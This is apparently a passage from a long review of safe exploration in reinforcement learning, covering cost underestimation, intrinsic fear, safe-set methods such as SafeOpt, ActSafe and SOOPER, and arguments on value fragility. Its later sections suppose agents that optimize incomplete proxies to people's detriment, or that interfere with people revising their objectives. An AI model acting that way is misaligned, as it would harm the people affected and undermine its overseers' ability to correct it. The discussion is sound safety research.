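An agent that is over its budget looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost, which tends to favour actions whose costs it has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lower of the two is 12 only if both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 8, so its average is 9. The agent then uses these low figures to estimate the costs of earlier states, so those estimates tend to be too low as well.

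A dangerous state can therefore look both safe and rewarding. To check this, Gao and colleagues compared agents' cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low for both CPO and a Lagrangian method.

Their remedy gives the agent a memory of the unsafe states it met under its previous policy. It adds an intrinsic cost to any state that resembles them:

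$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}$$

The sum runs over the ten closest states in the memory, $\ell_i$ is the distance to each, and $\xi$ is 0.001. A state identical to all ten has an intrinsic cost of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, before the algorithm rescales it. The cost falls to 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from each state, and to 0.1 at a distance of 1. The sum is a pseudo-count, like the one Bellemare and colleagues used for novelty, but it counts only visits to dangerous places.

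The total cost is $c^E + \beta c^I$, where $c^E$ is the cost from the environment, $c^I$ is the intrinsic cost, and $\beta$ is now the weight on $c^I$. The algorithm raises $\beta$ when cost estimates are too low, lowers it when they are too high, and shrinks it over time so that the agent does not stay overcautious.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks with a cost budget of 25, training agents for 10 million steps with each of six random seeds. In the four tasks where a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, average costs stayed within the budget throughout training. In the four navigation tasks, agents exceeded the budget much less than with earlier methods and earned similar or higher returns.

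A uniform increase in cost does not alone explain the improvement. When the researchers replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. The method cannot help until an agent has met a danger, because the memory contains only states that have already proved unsafe. For applications like driving, where this would be too harmful, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records. Ray and colleagues had identified the same limitation in standard methods that keep no record of past experience and "must continually experience unsafe events" to learn about them.

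### Learning to fear

An agent that has learned to avoid a danger can also forget it. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied agents that learn from a store of recent experience. Once the agent stops having accidents, newer experience gradually replaces the accidents in the store. The value it assigns to the dangerous state can then drift upwards until it goes back and has another accident. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that it shouldn't. A larger penalty does not solve the problem, because the penalty disappears from the store along with the accident.

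In one demonstration of the problem, a player on a hill earns more reward higher up but falls off if it goes past the top edge. A standard agent soon learned to turn back in time, but with further training it came to always walk uphill, and fell.

Their solution is a second network, the fear model $F$, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe states and states that came shortly before a catastrophe, and the algorithm never discards the dangerous ones. When the agent updates its estimate of an action's value, it moves towards

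$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ in the next state. On the hill, with a weight of 40 and a warning distance of five steps, the agents stopped falling within 14 runs. The warning has to come early enough. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, agents did badly when the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, because by then they could not save the pole.

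Fear had mixed effects in three Atari games, where the researchers counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the agent with fear scored higher and died less. In *Freeway*, it learned to cross the road while the ordinary agent scored nothing. In *Seaquest*, it scored higher but died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a strategy whose extra points outweighed the deaths, which is always possible with a penalty.

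They also proved that an accurate fear model lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time near danger. For a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5, as in the Atari games, and a share of 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. For the weight of 40 used on the hill and the same share, the bound is 0.4.

Unlike the mice, the fear model starts without any guess about danger. It needs catastrophes to learn from and somebody to label them. It can prevent an agent from repeating a mistake, but it can't help if the first fall does permanent damage.

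### Caution without curiosity

An agent can also have a penalty for harm and too little drive to explore. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to press a block with a force of more than 5 newtons, for a reward of 1. They wanted it to press gently, so they penalized each sudden increase in force $m$ by

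$$\frac{m}{1 + e^{-2(m-2)}}$$

An increase of 1 newton has a penalty of about 0.12, while an increase of 5 newtons has a penalty of almost 5. The hand would therefore lose about 4 points by hitting the block at full force. Building up to 5 newtons in five equal steps would add up to a penalty of about 0.6 and leave a net gain of 0.4. Gentle pressing was better than doing nothing, so the penalty was not too large for the task.

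The hand nevertheless learned to avoid all contact. Its early, clumsy touches brought penalties before it had earned the reward, so it stopped touching things and never discovered that a gentle press would be rewarded. The timid mice in Shen and Dayan's model kept their mistaken belief about the object in much the same way.

Without the penalty, a simulated hand rewarded only for surprises about its own movements and sensations hit things hard. Its strongest impact in a run was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. Adding the penalty brought this below 5 newtons, but the hand then mostly explored unusual finger positions and touched little. When the researchers gave it the pressing task, the hand failed to learn it.

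Rewarding curiosity about the penalty itself worked. Five networks learned to predict the penalty for each action, and the hand received a bonus when the prediction was wrong. An unlimited bonus would have rewarded violent impacts, whose penalties were unpredictable, so the researchers made it fade as the penalty grew. With this bonus, the hand learned the task as quickly as one with no penalty, while pressing gently.

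The bonus also offsets part of the penalty. In one of the settings that Huang and colleagues used, it cancels about 88% of the penalty for an impact of 2 newtons and almost none for an impact of 5 newtons. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a lower penalty for mild contact rather than from curiosity.

The researchers also tried a fragile block that broke under an impact of more than 3 newtons. Breaking it ended the attempt with a loss of 0.5, and pressing it successfully earned 5. A simulated hand with only the task reward broke the block a few times and then avoided it, so a hand could become too cautious to learn even without a separate penalty for force. The hand that was curious about the penalty learned this task too.

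In three runs of 25,000 training steps each on a real robot hand, curiosity about the penalty again worked best. With curiosity about its movements in general, the hand kept exploring its own complicated mechanics and had trouble learning to press a block.

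## Exploring only where safety can be inferred

The robot hand that was curious about its penalty learned which touches were too hard by making them, but an agent beside a ledge has to judge the danger before its first step. It could treat its own epistemic uncertainty as a warning and stay off the ledge when it cannot predict what will happen there, although a curious agent is attracted to that same uncertainty.

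Suppose $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the agent is about the outcome of an action, and a designer puts both curiosity and caution into one reward:

$$r = r_e + \beta\sigma - \lambda\sigma = r_e + (\beta-\lambda)\,\sigma$$

If $\beta = \lambda$, the two terms cancel and uncertainty has no effect on the agent. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the agent behaves exactly like one with no caution and a curiosity weight of 0.6. No choice of weights will make it investigate an unfamiliar lamp and avoid an equally unfamiliar ledge.

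Safe-set methods avoid this by using uncertainty in two separate places:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_\sigma(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} J_C(\pi, f) \le d$$

$J_\sigma(\pi)$ is the total uncertainty about how the world works that the agent expects to meet under policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the cost budget. $\mathcal{F}$ contains every model of the world that still fits the data, and $J_C(\pi, f)$ is the expected cost if model $f$ is correct. Judging a policy's safety by the model in $\mathcal{F}$ that gives it the highest expected cost is known as pessimism, and the policies that pass this test form the safe set. The agent ranks the policies in this set by $J_\sigma(\pi)$.

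Suppose a designer forbids any step with more than a 5% risk of falling, and the models that fit the agent's data give estimates of the risk on the ledge from 0 to 30%. The agent stays in the room, however little novelty remains there. More data may narrow the range, but a valid upper bound cannot drop below the true risk, which is 10%, so the agent never steps out. By contrast, the agent with an adjustable penalty stepped out in each of its first seven rounds of training.

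If the true risk were 1%, the agent could eventually cross the ledge. For example, after watching other agents cross 59 times without a fall, it could be 95% confident that the risk was below 5%. If the risk were 10%, 59 crossings in a row would succeed only about once in 500 times. Often, though, there are no other agents to watch, so the agent must infer how safe the ledge is from places where it is already allowed to stand.

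### Inferring safety from nearby measurements

The method comes from research on optimization. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) wanted to find the best setting of a system by trying settings one at a time, without ever trying one whose result fell below a safety threshold. They tested their algorithm, SafeOpt, on movie recommendation and on spinal cord stimulation, a medical treatment in which a bad setting would hurt the patient. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity at every point, with a margin of error that is narrow near past measurements and grows with distance from them.

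*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used a modified version of the algorithm to tune the controller of a small flying robot. At each step, the algorithm tries a setting already classified as safe that might be the best or might help certify others as safe. The most uncertain of these settings usually lie on the boundary of the safe set, so the search for information leads the algorithm to that boundary but not past it.

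SafeOpt can jump from any setting to any other, while a robot has to travel. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* adapted the method to movement. Suppose a rover needs ground with a firmness of at least 2, and firmness changes by no more than 0.5 per metre. If the rover's measurements put the firmness where it stands between 3 and 4, the ground one metre away must have a firmness of at least 2.5, and everything within 2 metres is firm enough. In general, the algorithm certifies a state $s$ if some state $s'$ in the safe set satisfies

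$$l(s') - L\,d(s, s') \ge h$$

where $l$ is the lower bound on the safety measure, $L$ is the fastest it can change with distance, $d(s,s')$ is the distance and $h$ is the threshold. Further measurements on the same spot might raise the lower bound to 3.4, which would certify everything within 2.8 metres.

The rover must also be able to reach a new state from the safe set and return through certified states. This keeps it out of a crater it could never leave, even if the crater floor is firm.

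The rover considers the states it may visit where a good measurement could certify new ground, and goes to the most uncertain one. A reading of 4, the top of the current range, would certify ground up to 4 metres away, so the spot is worth measuring again. Measuring a spot surrounded entirely by certified ground may certify nothing new, however uncertain the rover is about it. A plain novelty bonus would reward the rover for measuring anything unfamiliar, even where the result could not enlarge its safe set.

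With high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe state and, to within a chosen accuracy, certifies as safe every state that any algorithm could certify without entering one. This can still exclude large safe areas, because the rover will never explore a safe plateau if a strip of dangerous ground separates them. The proof assumes that the rover knows exactly where each movement will take it and is uncertain only about the ground.

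### ActSafe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead, and applied the method to whole policies instead of places. The algorithm, ActSafe, starts with at least one policy known to stay within the cost budget. Such a policy might come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. The agent runs a policy for one episode, updates its model of the world and then recalculates the safe set.

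For each certified policy $\pi'$, the agent has a pessimistic cost $P_n(\pi')$, the highest expected cost under any model that still fits the data after $n$ episodes. Another policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d$$

where $D$ limits how much the costs of the two policies can differ, given how differently they act. Suppose the budget is 25 and a certified policy has a pessimistic cost of 22. Policies within a distance of 3 then join the safe set. If new data lower the pessimistic cost to 15, policies within a distance of 10 can join.

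The agent therefore has to study the policies it may already use before it can use others. An agent that pursued only its task reward might never do this, and the best policy for the task may lie outside the initial safe set. For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe replaces the task reward with a reward for taking actions whose effects the agent is uncertain about. It then switches to the task reward, and the agent still chooses only from the safe set.

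As and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, every episode stays within the budget with high probability. They also proved that the final policy is close to the best policy that the safe set can grow to include. Their bound on the number of exploration episodes includes the episode length raised to the sixth power, so doubling the length multiplies that factor by 64.

The experiments compared ActSafe with two other algorithms on two standard control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole attached to a cart, with ten episodes of exploration each. The others were OPAX, which seeks uncertainty without any constraint, and a version of ActSafe without pessimism, which judged safety by its best-guess model. ActSafe never broke the safety constraints during learning, while both of the others did. On the pendulum, OPAX and ActSafe both explored widely, but only ActSafe stayed inside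 the safety boundary. ActSafe also ended with a lower reward than the other two.

The version without pessimism had the same constraint as ActSafe but still violated it. Its curiosity led it to try the policies it was least certain about, and best-guess cost estimates are most likely to be wrong for those policies.

As and colleagues also built a version that learns from camera images, with several neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. Networks with random starting weights cannot predict what is safe, so the researchers gave every method 200,000 warm-up steps in which unsafe behaviour was not penalized. These steps made up less than 5% of all the data, but a real robot would have to take them somewhere accidents did little damage. After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the constraints on Safety Gym much less than the competing methods, including CPO. LAMBDA earned slightly more reward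 than ActSafe but broke the constraints much more.

On three versions of the tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued only the task reward, and it exceeded the limit only once. An agent can therefore keep much of the benefit of curiosity while staying within a safe set, at least in simulated tasks where every episode starts over.

### What safety adds to the number of samples

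In reward-free exploration, an agent explores without a task and must then be able to find a good policy for any task it is given. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, proved that a safety limit has little effect on how the required number of episodes grows, even though the limit keeps the agent away from part of the world.

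Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable shortfall in reward. Without a safety limit, the best known bound is roughly $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With a limit on expected cost during exploration, it becomes roughly

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

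The agent needs a baseline policy that is already known to be safe. $\kappa$ is how far that policy's cost is below the limit, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost any policy could achieve. Huang and colleagues scale costs so that no episode can cost more than 1.

Once $\varepsilon$ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of episodes in both cases, and the dependence on the number of states is also the same. With a safety limit of 0.5, a policy that has no cost, $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about four times as large as without a limit. But $\Delta$ can never exceed the limit, so with a limit of 0.05 the bound is at least 400 times as large as without one. These are upper bounds that leave out constants, so an agent may need far fewer episodes. Still, "nearly no additional" is accurate only when the limit is fairly loose.

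The agent first repeats the baseline policy until it has good estimates of what that policy does. Then, among the policies whose estimated cost plus a margin for error is within the limit, it runs the one it is most uncertain about. The agent also learns enough about dangerous policies this way, because the limit applies only to the expected cost of an episode. The proof uses mixtures in which the agent follows the baseline in most episodes and a more dangerous policy in the rest.

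The agent beside the ledge could do the same if the 5% limit applied to its average risk instead of to each step. If the worst plausible risk were 30%, it could step out one time in six, and more often as that upper bound fell. Safety requires little sacrifice here, partly because the agent still goes to dangerous places, only less often. It also starts afresh in every episode, so no fall is permanent.

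*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) sets a stricter standard. It adds up the harm above a threshold at every step, so that safe steps cannot compensate for dangerous ones. It also counts a state as potentially unsafe if every available action might eventually lead to harm, as when a car is going too fast to stop.

Their agent has no baseline policy and knows of no safe actions, so it cannot avoid violations completely. It treats states as safe until it has evidence that they are unsafe, and its total violation over $T$ steps grows roughly as $\sqrt{ST}$. With $S = 100$ states, and ignoring constants, the total is 10,000 after a million steps and 100,000 after 100 million. Xiong and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $S$ and $T$. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by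 a clear amount, the bound on the total does not grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, but the agent still has to enter some unsafe states to discover them.

### Filters and rescue policies

A simpler way to make an existing agent safer is to check each action just before the agent takes it. A safety filter replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and a shield blocks actions that designers identified in advance as unsafe. As and colleagues point out that a filter can be added to almost any learning algorithm but can make exploration arbitrarily bad.

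Suppose the curious agent plans its route with a map of novelty, without accounting for the filter. The ledge has the highest bonus, so the agent chooses to step onto it, but the filter keeps it in the room. Because the ledge remains unvisited, its bonus does not fall, and the agent makes the same choice at the next step. It could keep trying to reach the ledge indefinitely while a harmless corridor remains unexplored. A safe-set method removes the ledge from the options before ranking them, so the agent would go to the corridor.

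Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, used a second policy to make an agent safer without stopping it from exploring. They first trained this policy, the guide, in a controlled environment where accidents were acceptable. The guide had no task, but it was rewarded for moving as far as possible at each step and had a limit on unsafe behavior. A student then learned the real task. In the more successful version, the student acted until the first unsafe event in an episode, and the guide controlled the rest of the episode.

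On three navigation tasks in Safety Gym, this method was one of only two that stayed within the safety limit throughout training, and the other needed an expert that had already learned the real task. When the guide chose all the actions, training was safe, but the student did not learn a good safe policy. A guide without the reward for movement was also safe, but it explored less, and its student took longer to learn.

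The guide takes over only after something has gone wrong. This works in Safety Gym because the limit allows several unsafe steps per episode, but it might not prevent a fall from the ledge, which could be the first unsafe event.

### Policy priors and sampled models

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that switches to the safe policy before the harm occurs. SOOPER adds the cost so far in an episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes its preferred action and then follows the safe policy. If the total would reach the budget, the agent switches to the safe policy immediately. For example, if the budget is 25 and the cost so far is 15, the agent may take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 8 but not one with a cost of 12, ignoring discounting.

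SOOPER also discourages an agent from repeatedly attempting a forbidden action. The agent practises in its own model of the world, where an episode ends as soon as the safe policy would have to take over. The agent then receives only a low estimate of the reward that the safe policy would have earned. It would therefore learn that trying to reach the ledge earns it nothing extra.

ActSafe can perform arbitrarily badly on the task while it explores. SOOPER pursues the task from the start, with a bonus for uncertainty, and Wendl and colleagues proved that its average shortfall per episode approaches zero. SOOPER kept to the constraints throughout training in five simulated tasks where its initial safe policy came from a slightly inaccurate simulator. It also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the reward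 of its initial safe policy, and its measured costs stayed within the limit.

In theory, a pessimistic algorithm finds the worst of infinitely many models. This is usually impossible, so practical algorithms approximate it and lose the formal guarantee. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) address this gap by drawing a finite number of models at random and requiring a policy to be safe, with a small margin, in every one.

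The guarantee holds if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. If each has a probability $p$ of being close enough, the number needed for a failure probability of $\delta$ is

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

In their bound, $p$ shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. If it halves with each one and $\delta$ is 5%, four quantities require 47 models, and 45 quantities, as in their race car test, would require about 100 trillion. Vignola and colleagues say far fewer are enough in practice. For the car, they used a set of neural networks, which the guarantee does not cover.

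They also made curiosity a requirement. Their agent maximizes its task reward, but each policy must meet a minimum amount of uncertainty and stay within the cost limit. The uncertainty requirement has no effect if the best policy for the task is already informative enough, and exploration ends when no safe policy can meet it. On the pendulum, this agent approached the best policy faster than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration. A version that checked safety only in the average model broke the safety constraint on both the pendulum and the cart, as did ActSafe without pessimism.

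### Cheaper estimates

Many of these guarantees rely on Gaussian processes, which are slow to update because the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Doubling the measurements multiplies the computation by eight. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement then takes the same small amount of computation, however many came before.

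Murali and colleagues tested the method on Mars terrain data, divided into a grid of 40 by 40 cells, and counted slopes steeper than 29 degrees as unsafe. Their method explored in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while an older method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. They also report 1,979 certified safe states, compared with 674 for the older method, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, so the larger figure cannot be a count of distinct cells.

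The estimate that takes less computation needs more measurements. Its margin of error includes a term $L\lambda$, where $\lambda$ here is the radius of the area it averages over. This term does not shrink with more data. It was 0.08 in the experiments, so the method might never certify a safe cell whose safety value was only slightly above the threshold.

### What designers must supply

All of these methods need a cost function or safety measure that specifies the harms to avoid. The Mars rover avoids steep slopes because its designers chose slope as the measure. If the cost function omits injuries, even the worst plausible model assigns zero cost to a lever that may injure somebody, and the agent's uncertainty about the lever makes pulling it more attractive. Unlike a safe-set method, an agent that asks a mentor can avoid harms that nobody has listed.

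The methods also need a safe place or policy to start from to guarantee safety from the first step. Huang and colleagues note that many engineering systems already have one, such as a rule-based controller. SOOPER's safe policy must also be able to take over wherever the learner has taken the agent, so its proof assumes that, from any state, this policy would incur no more cost than the best policy for the task. Both SOOPER and the method of Vignola and colleagues rely on resets between episodes, and both papers list learning without resets as an open problem.

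The agent's uncertainty must also be well calibrated, meaning that its range of plausible models must contain the truth as often as it is supposed to. If the agent estimates the ledge's risk at 0 to 4% when it is really 10%, it will step out under a 5% limit. The same can happen if the designer sets $L$ too low and the ground gives way more suddenly than the formula allows. Even when the assumptions hold, Murali and colleagues' setting of $\delta = 0.05$ allows a violation in up to one run in 20.

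Calibration is hardest for neural networks, which the camera-based version of ActSafe and both race cars depended on. The premature agreement between models that Jarrett and colleagues warned about cuts exploration short. In a safe-set method, it also lowers the pessimistic cost, so the agent may treat the ledge as safe before it has learned enough about it.

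## Whether one part of a value can be installed without the others

Safe-set methods treat caution as a component that designers can write separately and attach to a curious agent. Some writers doubt that human values come apart so neatly. Their doubt can mean any of three things:

- Designers cannot specify one part of a value without specifying the rest.
- One part does not do its work without the rest.
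- One part is not even the same thing without the rest.

### Specifying novelty and specifying caution

Designers can specify a novelty reward on its own. The bonus $1/\sqrt{n}$ takes one line to write and has no term for danger, the task or other people.

Such a formula may not capture what people mean by novelty. A player who knows a game level by heart does not find it new when someone slightly changes the colours, but an agent that counts exact screens treats it as new. One agent that Mantiuk and colleagues built kept receiving a bonus for familiar things because its encoding of them had shifted. People judge which differences matter partly by what else they care about, so a doctor and a burglar would notice different things in an unfamiliar house. A designer who wanted an agent to share the human sense of novelty would have to specify some of those other interests too.

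Risk sensitivity is harder to specify alone. CVaR gives more weight to worse outcomes, but the agent's reward determines which outcomes are worse. This is why no value of $\alpha$ kept the curious agent off the ledge once almost no novelty remained.

A cost function fills that gap with a list of harms, but the list may have to be very long. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure how much a designer must communicate. Suppose the designer's true preferences are $r^*$, and the agent builds its reward function $\hat{r}$ from a message of $k$ bits. Then

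$$k \ge \mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat{r})$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is the information that $\hat{r}$ contains about $r^*$. They argue that a safe reward function for a very capable agent would need an impractically large amount of this information. Their result covers fixed reward functions that judge only outcomes. It does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as training an agent to imitate people. Designers can therefore specify part of what they want, but an agent that pursues that part very capably may not be safe.

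### A good future without boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that one missing part of human values can ruin the rest. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, by which he means the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Once this mind has found the best possible experience, it replays that experience until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would be nearly worthless.

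Yudkowsky gives two other examples. One mind wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but does not care whether it has done so. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

The exploring agent is the opposite of Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, because it seeks novelty and lacks nearly everything else, but its future can be just as empty. An agent with a noisy television and a remote control may forever watch random pictures that never repeat but are not worth seeing.

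Some purely curious agents did much better than that in video games. But people had designed those games for human players, so the games' design made up for some of what the agents' reward lacked.

### Whether a good explorer gets bored anyway

Designers may not need to build boredom into an agent. People presumably evolved boredom because it was useful, since a creature that never tires of the best thing it knows will miss better things. Any capable agent faces the same problem, so it might develop something like boredom on its own.

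Yudkowsky anticipates this reply and answers that most agents with a fixed goal would explore only as much as is efficient, then repeat the best option they had found. The Bayesian agent in Cohen and colleagues' example does this, and even an agent that never stops exploring may explore less and less often. Neither agent resembles a person who wants to do something new every week.

Yudkowsky's answer is most convincing in a world that stays the same. If the world keeps changing, or better methods remain to be found, exploration can stay useful for a very long time. Still, an agent that explores only as a means will stop once it expects to lose more than it gains by exploring, while people often want novelty even when it gains them nothing. He argues that evolution turned a useful means into something people want for its own sake.

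Adding a novelty bonus to a machine does the same thing deliberately, and this can go wrong even if the bonus is small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward. But after reaching the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in the common state.

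Suppose the terminal goal gives a reward of 100 and the agent can reach it once in 1,000 steps, for an average of about 0.1 per step. The instrumental goal has a true reward of −1 per step, but a designer who sees that it is useful adds a bonus of 1.2 for being there, which raises its reward to 0.2. The agent now gets the most reward by staying at the instrumental goal. The agent that Chen and colleagues found lingering in a corridor of moving dots had the same problem. Caron and colleagues recommend a bonus that fades, which reduces this risk by making novelty a temporary means again.

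### How hard the agent optimizes

Yudkowsky is concerned with minds powerful enough to shape the whole future. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the role of this power in Yudkowsky's argument. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary situations but disagree about extreme ones. If an agent with slightly wrong values searches a few ordinary options, it will probably pick one that the right values also rate highly. If it searches a vast number, it may find an option that scores best on its own values for reasons unrelated to the right ones.

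Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give an example with two trains approaching a junction. People value the four possible settings of the switches at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last of these is a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. Suppose it chooses setting $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$e^{k\,g(x)}$$

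where $g(x)$ is the value it assigns to that setting and $k$ is how hard it optimizes. When $k$ is 0, it chooses at random, and the average result is worth 0.5 to people. At $k = 1$ the average is 0.49, at $k = 20$ it is 0.11, and at $k = 50$ it is below 0.01. The agent makes the same single mistake each time, but the mistake hardly matters until the agent optimizes hard.

Cross and colleagues prove that an agent with disastrous values can pass quite strict tests of how closely its values match human ones. They do not estimate how often training would produce such an agent, and they expect most natural value functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

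Carlsmith accepts that optimization could drive slightly different values apart, but does not think anyone has shown that small errors are always fatal. He points out that the same reasoning would apply between people. Some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers nearly worthless. Yet Carlsmith thinks that many people, given complete power over the future, would do far better than a machine that wanted only paperclips. If so, small differences in values may matter less than the argument suggests. He also writes that mildly pursuing two similar sets of values tends to produce similar behaviour, so some degree of extremity seems important to the argument, though how much is an open question.

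An agent with only a novelty bonus lacks almost everything that people care about, so its values are more than slightly wrong and it can do harm without optimizing very hard. For example, the agent beside the ledge only compared two numbers before stepping out.

Greater capability would let such an agent do more damage. Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe and only great competence leads to catastrophe. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent one that maximized an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world. They also prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can make it useful even though its objective is wrong. But their results concern disasters far worse than a broken machine, and a weak robot that moves at random beside a ledge can still fall off or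 land on someone.

### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result about incomplete objectives. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, and people's utility $U$ rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. Each attribute $i$ also has a minimum value $b_i$. People give a robot a proxy objective that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes.

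If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes. Let $x$ be how much an agent discovers and $y$ the safety of the people around it. Utility is $x + y$, neither attribute can be negative, and resources require that

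$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The world starts with 3 units each of $x$ and $y$, for a utility of 6. An agent that maximizes only discovery ends with $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, so utility falls to about 4.25. The best possible state has about 3.32 units of each and a utility of about 6.64.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. This condition, compactness, roughly means that whatever standard is chosen, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that standard. Under this condition, people end up below the standard whenever some omitted attribute can fall low enough. If safety in Neth's example could fall to −10, the agent would give up ten units of safety to raise discovery only from 4.25 to 4.32, and utility would drop to about −5.7.

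Neth argues that compactness is too weak to guarantee harm when the lowest values are not very low. For example, if the world starts with 2 units of each attribute, the same agent raises utility from 4 to 4.25. Neth also considers compactness too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, even though omitting an attribute can do harm in those cases too.

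The curious game-players were closer to Neth's second example. Restarting the game was boring, so they survived as a by-product of seeking novelty. The theorem also applies to them only loosely, because it assumes a fixed proxy that depends on the state of the world, while a novelty bonus changes with the agent's experience.

Adding the missing attribute to the proxy is not enough if its weight is wrong. If the agent maximizes $x + wy$ with any weight $w$ below 1/19 (about 0.05), it still ends with no safety. With a weight of 1/4, it ends with $x = 4$ and $y = 2$, which is no better than the starting point. Cross and colleagues prove a general version. If there is a state that people would consider terrible, and in which no attribute can rise without another falling, then some proxy that includes every attribute leads to that state.

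Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The robot could leave the omitted attributes as they are. If it holds safety at 3, discovery can rise to about 3.58, and utility reaches 6.58, close to the best possible. They acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are many and unknown. Alternatively, people could revise the proxy regularly, provided the robot does not change the world too quickly or interfere with the revisions.

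### Curiosity and the unity of the virtues

Even if caution and curiosity both need other values to work well, each might still be the same thing without them. Aristotle denied something like this about the virtues. *The unity of the virtues in Aristotle, in Alexander of Aphrodisias* explains that he distinguished natural virtue, which children and animals can have, from true virtue. A natural virtue becomes a true one only through practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for. He thought a person with practical wisdom has all the virtues, so nobody can truly have one without the others.

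On this view, a person who walks into danger without recognizing it has a natural boldness that can look like courage but isn't an incomplete form of it. Likewise, a novelty-seeking agent without caution would have at most a raw drive, not part of the virtue of curiosity. That drive could become a virtue only if the agent could also judge which questions are worth answering and what it should risk or give up to answer them.

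Aristotle may have had more than one account of what unifies the virtues. Wolt argues that practical wisdom unifies them in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, while a separate virtue, "nobility-and-goodness", does so in the *Eudemian Ethics*.

Many modern philosophers reject this strong unity. Badhwar (1996), in *The limited unity of virtue*, holds that the virtues are united only within particular areas of life, so a person might be fair and generous at home but neither at work. According to *A Defence of Aristotle's Unity of the Virtues*, Robert Adams and Christine Swanton go further and argue that both the virtues and practical wisdom are modular.

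Experiments on animals and brain-damaged patients cannot settle this dispute, because they concern natural dispositions, which Aristotle already thought could occur separately. They can test the simpler claim that curiosity stays the same when caution is missing. The mouse model, which treats curiosity and caution as separate quantities, is consistent with it. S.M.'s case may not be. If Paré and Quirk are right about the amygdala, her brain damage changed her curiosity as well as her fear.

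### Human curiosity and intrinsic reward

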